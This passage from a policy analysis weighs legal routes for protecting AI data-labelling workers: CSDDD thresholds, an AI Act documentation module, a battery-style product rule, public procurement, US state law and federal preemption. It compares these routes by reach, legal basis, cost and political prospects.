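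Johnston also suggests turning the CSDDD into a regulation, which would bind companies directly instead of through 27 national laws. He notes that the EU made the same change for data protection, but doubts that it is politically likely here, because the EU could have chosen a regulation in the first place. The European Union's *ΟΔΗΓΙΑ (ΕΕ) 2026/470* (2026), the Greek text of Omnibus I, is based on Articles 50 and 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 50 allows only directives, so a regulation would need to be based on Article 114, which covers single-market rules, or on another article.

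Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is another possible test. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, combines it with financial thresholds, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The table compares the options.

| Test | Who would be covered | Who could escape |
|---|---|---|
| CSDDD: €1.5 billion in turnover, plus 5,000 employees for European companies | Google, Microsoft and probably Anthropic | Mistral, and foreign developers that give models away |
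| Johnston: $10 million in revenue or 100,000 users in a country | Almost any foreign developer with a popular product | Developers of downloaded models, if nobody can count the users |
| FRONTIER Act, basic tier: a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers that use the most computing power | Developers that train capable models more efficiently |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier: also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Well-funded developers | Companies that cheaply fine-tune other developers' models |

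The amount of compute a developer uses is a poor guide to how much labour it relies on. A developer can use enormous computing power on synthetic data, while a modest fine-tuning run may depend on thousands of people. Spending on data work would be a better test. In the worked example, the 6,000 data workers' wages come to about $168 million a year if everyone works 160 hours a month. A $10 million threshold would easily cover that developer, however few people it employed directly.

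### A labour module in the AI Act

The AI Act already applies to European and foreign developers of general-purpose models, regardless of size. A one-page addition to the documentation they keep for regulators could list each vendor and subcontractor, the country and type of work, the lowest and median pay, and the daily limits on workers' exposure to distressing material. Most developers would have the vendors' names in their accounts. Collecting the other information would take more work, but far less than setting up a full due diligence system.

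The legal basis is less secure. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, relies on Article 114. That article excludes measures on "the rights and interests of employed persons". A developer could argue that a question about wages is a labour rule presented as product documentation. The Commission could reply that the module only requires disclosure, that many data workers are contractors, and that the CSDDD also partly relies on Article 114. That reply seems good enough to justify asking for vendors' names, but a court might be less willing to accept it for questions about pay.

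The Commission can change the annexes that list the required documentation without going through a full legislative procedure, but only to reflect technological developments. It could plausibly justify adding a question about annotation methods and suppliers on that ground. For questions about wages, Parliament and the member states would probably need to amend the law.

EU lawmakers can work quickly when they agree. They adopted the latest changes to the AI Act less than eight months after the Commission proposed them in November 2025. But those changes were meant to simplify the Act and, as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026) reports, to extend deadlines for high-risk systems. A proposal to add duties would meet more resistance.

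A documentation module would also be a disclosure rule, with no duty to correct anything. A developer could truthfully report that its data workers earned $1.43 an hour and comply fully. The AI Office would learn about the problem but would have to pass it to an authority that could act on it.

### A product rule like the one for batteries

The EU's Batteries Regulation of 2023 ties due diligence to a product. Companies that put batteries on the EU market must examine their supply of cobalt, lithium, nickel and natural graphite for harm to people and the environment. They must have a system that records each material's supplier, country of origin and quantity, and the transactions between the mine and the company's immediate supplier. An independent organisation, called a notified body, verifies the company's due diligence policy and audits it periodically. As adopted, the regulation exempted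 companies with turnover below €40 million from these duties.

An equivalent rule for AI would list a model's materials: labelled examples, human rankings, licensed archives, crawled pages and synthetic data. A developer couldn't offer a frontier model in the EU until a verifier had approved the developer's system for tracing these materials. As with batteries, the verifier would approve the system once and audit it regularly rather than examine every model. That would suit developers that release new versions every few weeks.

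This route has the widest reach. It would apply equally to developers in Paris and San Francisco, and EU product law generally covers products that a business gives away as well as those it sells. Exclusion from the market is also easier to enforce than a fine.

The battery rules, however, have been delayed. The Commission proposed them in December 2020, and their due diligence duties were supposed to apply from August 2025. The EU postponed those duties to August 2027, partly because too few organisations were ready to do the verification. Frontier AI has a similar shortage of auditors. These auditors would depend even more on records, because testing a model can't identify the vendors behind it in the way that a laboratory test can detect cobalt in a battery. A strict market rule might also lead developers to drop risky vendors instead of improving conditions at them, as the OECD has observed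 of other product laws.

### Public buyers and state laws

A public buyer can ask for labour records in its next tender. California already requires its suppliers of uniforms and other clothing to certify that the clothing was not made in a sweatshop, and to give officials reasonable access to records. A ministry buying a chatbot could ask for the names of the labelling vendors, a minimum wage in their contracts, and a waiver of secrecy obligations for workers who complain.

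Procurement has an unusual advantage in AI because a developer normally trains one model for all its customers. A requirement from a single large buyer could therefore improve conditions for the workers behind every customer's copy. A clothing company, by contrast, can make one batch of shirts in a good factory for a demanding customer and the rest elsewhere. An AI developer can decline the contract, however, and probably would if a small city asked for the developer's payroll data. EU procurement law lets buyers set social conditions only if they relate to what is being bought. A condition on the people who labelled data for a chatbot should pass this test, but one on the developer's general labour policy might not.

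American states have to avoid making foreign policy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the US Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised the state's suppliers for doing business with Burma, because it conflicted with federal sanctions. A state procurement rule that singled out Kenya or China would be legally riskier than one that set the same conditions for every country.

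States can also legislate for all developers. Johnston suggests California, because of its huge economy and its many AI companies, and Delaware, where two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated. Delaware seems a poor prospect because it earns much of its public revenue from incorporations, and a company that dislikes its laws can reincorporate in Nevada or Texas. California is more promising because a developer can't easily give up its customers there. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, even when the farm is in another state. That gives California some room to regulate how companies make what they sell, but the Ninth Circuit's ruling on suppliers' emissions limits what the state can make them say about other businesses.

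Johnston also proposes testing California's existing Transparency in Supply Chains Act in court. If a phone maker uses AI to manage suppliers, write invoices or draft sales contracts, advocates could argue that the AI company belongs to the phone's "direct supply chain". If the court agreed, the phone maker would have to disclose what it does about slavery and trafficking at the AI company's suppliers. The argument is ingenious but unlikely to succeed, because invoicing software is hardly part of a phone. Johnston acknowledges that even a victory would not extend the Act to fair pay and psychological safety. His alternative, amending the Act to cover services and more human rights, is simpler.

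At the federal level, he proposes either a new due diligence statute or a modified version of H.R. 1187, a corporate disclosure bill. The House passed that bill by one vote in 2021, but the Senate never passed it.

### Comparing the routes

The dates and political chances in this table are rough estimates. Procurement and state law have separate rows because they differ on almost every point.

| Route | Reach | Legal basis | Cost to developers | Earliest effect | Political chance |
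|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on the CSDDD | Companies the directive already covers | The directive's provision for guidelines | Low | 2027 as advice, 2029 in practice | Good |
| New CSDDD thresholds | Depends on the test; could include Mistral | Articles 50 and 114 | Moderate for large developers, heavy for small ones | Late 2030s through the review, sooner if the Commission acts early | Poor at present |
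| AI Act module | Developers of general-purpose models in the EU, except some open-source ones | Article 114, with doubts about wages | Low to moderate | 2028 | Fair for vendors' names, poor for wages |
| Product rule | Any model supplied commercially in the EU | Article 114, with the same doubts | High | 2032 or later | Poor |
| Public procurement | Developers that want the contract | The buyer's right to set terms | Low | The next tender | Good where the buyer is willing |
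| US state law | Developers doing business in the state | State legislative power, within constitutional limits | Moderate | 2028 | Uncertain until Congress acts |

The easier options can be combined. The Commission could write the guidance and revise the AI Act's documentation while a few public buyers test the labour questions in their contracts. If developers answer those questions without much trouble, it will be harder to argue that a binding law is impossible. A product rule would be justified only if these measures failed or verifiers became much easier to find.

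Johnston thinks self-regulation may be the most feasible option in the short term. He wants developers to publish and enforce supplier codes, monitor vendors and open complaint channels, and suggests that some could market themselves as "ethical AI". Developers' lawyers may be more cautious. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. A developer that published a promise of fair pay and then ignored Vendor D's invoices could be worse off for having made the promise public.

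### Supporters and opponents

Johnston is unusual in proposing a due diligence law with AI training in mind. Most other support comes from groups that want something broader or focus mainly on a related problem. While the EU was negotiating the original directive, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked in *BHRRC calls for the CSDDD to cover downstream impacts of technology* for it to cover technology companies' full value chain, including the effects of their products. The final text covered much less of the downstream value chain. In 2025 an article on TriplePundit, a news site about responsible business, connected the directive to data work, suggesting that it might soon push companies to look at the exploitation behind their AI tools.

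Trade unions have mostly defended the protections they already had. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, wrote jointly to members of the European Parliament in 2025, arguing that removing civil liability and weakening the duties would let unscrupulous companies undercut those that do proper due diligence. Social Europe's *Trade Unions Resist EU Bid to Weaken Corporate Sustainability Laws* reports a similar open letter from two federations of manufacturing, energy and mining unions.

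Members of the European Parliament have shown more interest in people managed by AI than in people who train it. In November 2025, the Parliament's employment committee voted 41 to 6 to ask for a directive on algorithmic management that would, among other things, stop employers from hiring or firing people solely because of an algorithm's decision, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee maintains its call for directive on AI*. In a statement published by industriAll Europe, ETUC says it wants the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act to let workers challenge automated decisions and to give unions access to relevant data. Software often assigns labellers' tasks and rates their work, so both proposals could help labellers in Europe, though probably neither would help those in Nairobi.

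The opponents currently have more influence. They include German business associations, which object to national rules stricter than the EU's, and the US government, which objects to the EU regulating American companies. The libertarian Cato Institute favours light regulation of AI in general. These opponents have rarely had to address data labelling specifically, because hardly anyone in power has proposed regulating it.

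### Compliance cost and competition

Nobody seems to have estimated what due diligence on a training pipeline would cost, but the worked example allows a rough calculation. Suppose the developer employs five specialists at $200,000 each, reviews its four vendors and eleven subcontractors at $50,000 each, and pays $1 million to have its training records audited. The total is

5 × $200,000 + 15 × $50,000 + $1,000,000 = $2.75 million a year

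Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, so a programme costing $2.75 million would take less than 0.01% of it. The share would still be very small if every assumption were doubled. For a developer at Johnston's proposed threshold of $10 million in revenue, the same programme would take more than a quarter of revenue. A small developer would have fewer vendors to review, but it would still need one person to run the system and another to check it.

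Correcting problems could cost more than finding them. Raising the pay of the 5,100 lower-paid workers from $3 to $5 an hour would cost about $19.6 million a year, seven times as much as the compliance programme. A frontier developer could afford that too. Unlike spending on questionnaires, the money would go to the people the law is supposed to help.

Johnston responds to concerns about innovation that lawmakers can phase in the rules, and that the rules would probably apply only to large, sophisticated companies. A transition period would help, but a threshold of $10 million or 100,000 users could also cover small companies, because a start-up with ten employees can reach 100,000 users in a week.

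He is more candid about competition. He accepts that the cost of due diligence creates a barrier to entry and that established developers might even welcome a law for that reason, but he hopes AI will make the work cheaper. Scaling the duties to a developer's size would be more dependable. Under the FRONTIER Act, which addresses catastrophic risk, all frontier developers publish transparency reports, large ones also undergo annual audits, and only very large ones must pay for continuing assessment by a licensed verifier. A labour law could similarly ask a small developer for a list of vendors and their minimum pay, and reserve full audits for companies that spend heavily on data work. Shared reviews of vendors would further reduce the advantage of large developers.

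### American objections to European rules

In their letter, ETUC and the AFL-CIO criticise a 2025 joint trade statement by the EU and the United States. They say the statement included commitments to "very negative changes" to the CSDDD's civil liability rules and to how the directive applies to American companies.

The present thresholds make the American complaint look more reasonable, because they can cover an American developer but not a European one of the same size. A product rule, or a turnover test that applied equally to both, would remove that grievance but wouldn't satisfy officials who think the EU should have no say over a San Francisco company's contractors in Kenya. The EU would answer that any country may set conditions for selling in its own market, as California does with pork.

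### Jobs in poorer countries

Johnston accepts that human rights laws may eliminate some relatively well-paid jobs in low-income countries and encourage automation, but he considers this preferable to ignoring violations. A data worker who lost her job might reasonably disagree, and the experience of Congolese miners and Sama's staff shows the risk is real.

The risk depends on what the law requires. The $2 raise would increase the total wage bill by about 12% in the worked example, because most of the money already goes to the experts. That seems unlikely to make a developer abandon human data. A heavy penalty for every problem found at a foreign subcontractor could, because the cheapest way to avoid the penalty would be to stop buying there. Drafters can reduce this risk by penalizing developers only when they fail to act on a problem, and by requiring notice and severance pay when a contract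 ends. Some automation might be welcome to the people who label descriptions of violence, provided they can move to other work.

Johnston also discusses the criticism that human rights are a Western idea imposed on other cultures. He replies that non-Western countries helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles unanimously. He leaves open the question of neocolonialism, which arises because most due diligence laws reach far beyond the countries that pass them. Drafters could at least consult groups such as Kenya's Data Labelers Association before deciding on their behalf.

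### Safety under a human rights law

A law meant to protect data workers could make models less safe. Johnston gives the example of a developer that has to stop exposing workers to disturbing material and therefore stops using them to filter it. More harmful text and images might then reach users, possibly millions of them. Johnston says lawmakers will have to weigh the protection of workers against the safety of users. They could avoid the worst of this conflict by limiting hours, requiring treatment and giving workers a right to refuse, instead of treating all exposure as a violation.

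Conversely, a human rights law may do too little for safety while giving the impression that lawmakers have dealt with it. Commission guidance can't add model safety to the CSDDD's annex, so the AI Act, whose supervisors can examine models, should cover records of fine-tuning data and starting models. Due diligence law should cover wages and complaints, and a single index of data batches could serve both laws.

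### Why the EU retreated

The EU narrowed its due diligence law because political debate shifted from factory disasters to slow growth. Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the Commission on European competitiveness described sustainability reporting and due diligence rules as a major regulatory burden. In May 2025, the German chancellor and the French president each called for the EU to abandon the directive. The EU also faced pressure from the United States.

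The majority in Parliament also changed. In October 2025, Parliament narrowly rejected a compromise that the centre-right had made with the Socialists and liberals. Three weeks later, the centre-right passed its position with the support of parties further to the right. The same Parliament sits until 2029, so lower thresholds are unlikely before then. Guidance depends less on these votes, but the Commission would write it, and the Commission proposed the cuts.

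Legislators could still treat AI as a special case. A law aimed at a few very rich developers, most of them American, wouldn't burden the European manufacturers that complained about the CSDDD, but it would be the kind of law most likely to annoy the US government.

### Federal preemption and the new Congress

State rules in the United States will hold only if Congress does not override, or preempt, them. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump called for a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI" and suggested a federal disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state laws. Johnston, who finished his article before the order, added a note saying that the order made both federal and state action less feasible for at least three years. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House went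 further in a later framework, saying that states should not regulate AI development at all because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

An executive order can't repeal state laws by itself, and Congress has been reluctant to override them. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

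Their FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, is narrower. According to Rep. Trahan's office, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in "catastrophic-risk transparency", outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws and states' own procurement rules, so a state could still ask about labelling when it buys a chatbot.

It is harder to tell whether the bill would preempt a state law requiring audits of labelling vendors. If "catastrophic-risk" limits the whole list, the state law would survive, because low pay in Nairobi isn't a catastrophic risk in the bill's sense. If it limits only "transparency", a developer could argue that Congress had forbidden states to require any new third-party audits of AI developers. A state could reduce the risk of preemption by writing a due diligence law for all large companies rather than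 for AI alone. Johnston favours neither approach outright, but notes that a general law would avoid the complaint that lawmakers were singling out one industry.

The midterm elections have probably improved the prospects for state rules. WilmerHale puts the Democrats at 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, and expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) predicts that Congress will pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act early next year, with narrower preemption of state law.

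The president could still veto it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees the need to survive a veto as an opportunity for light-touch regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted and all Democrats were in favour, an override would need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. Hashim thinks the president might sign such a bill, because the election defeat and softer opposition from AI companies have changed his incentives.

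A new federal statute may not address data workers. According to WilmerHale, the AI issues that candidates campaigned on were job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The Democrats' control of committees may help sooner. WilmerHale expects them to use hearings, document requests and subpoenas from early in the new Congress, and a committee could ask for a developer's contracts with its labelling vendors without the president's signature.
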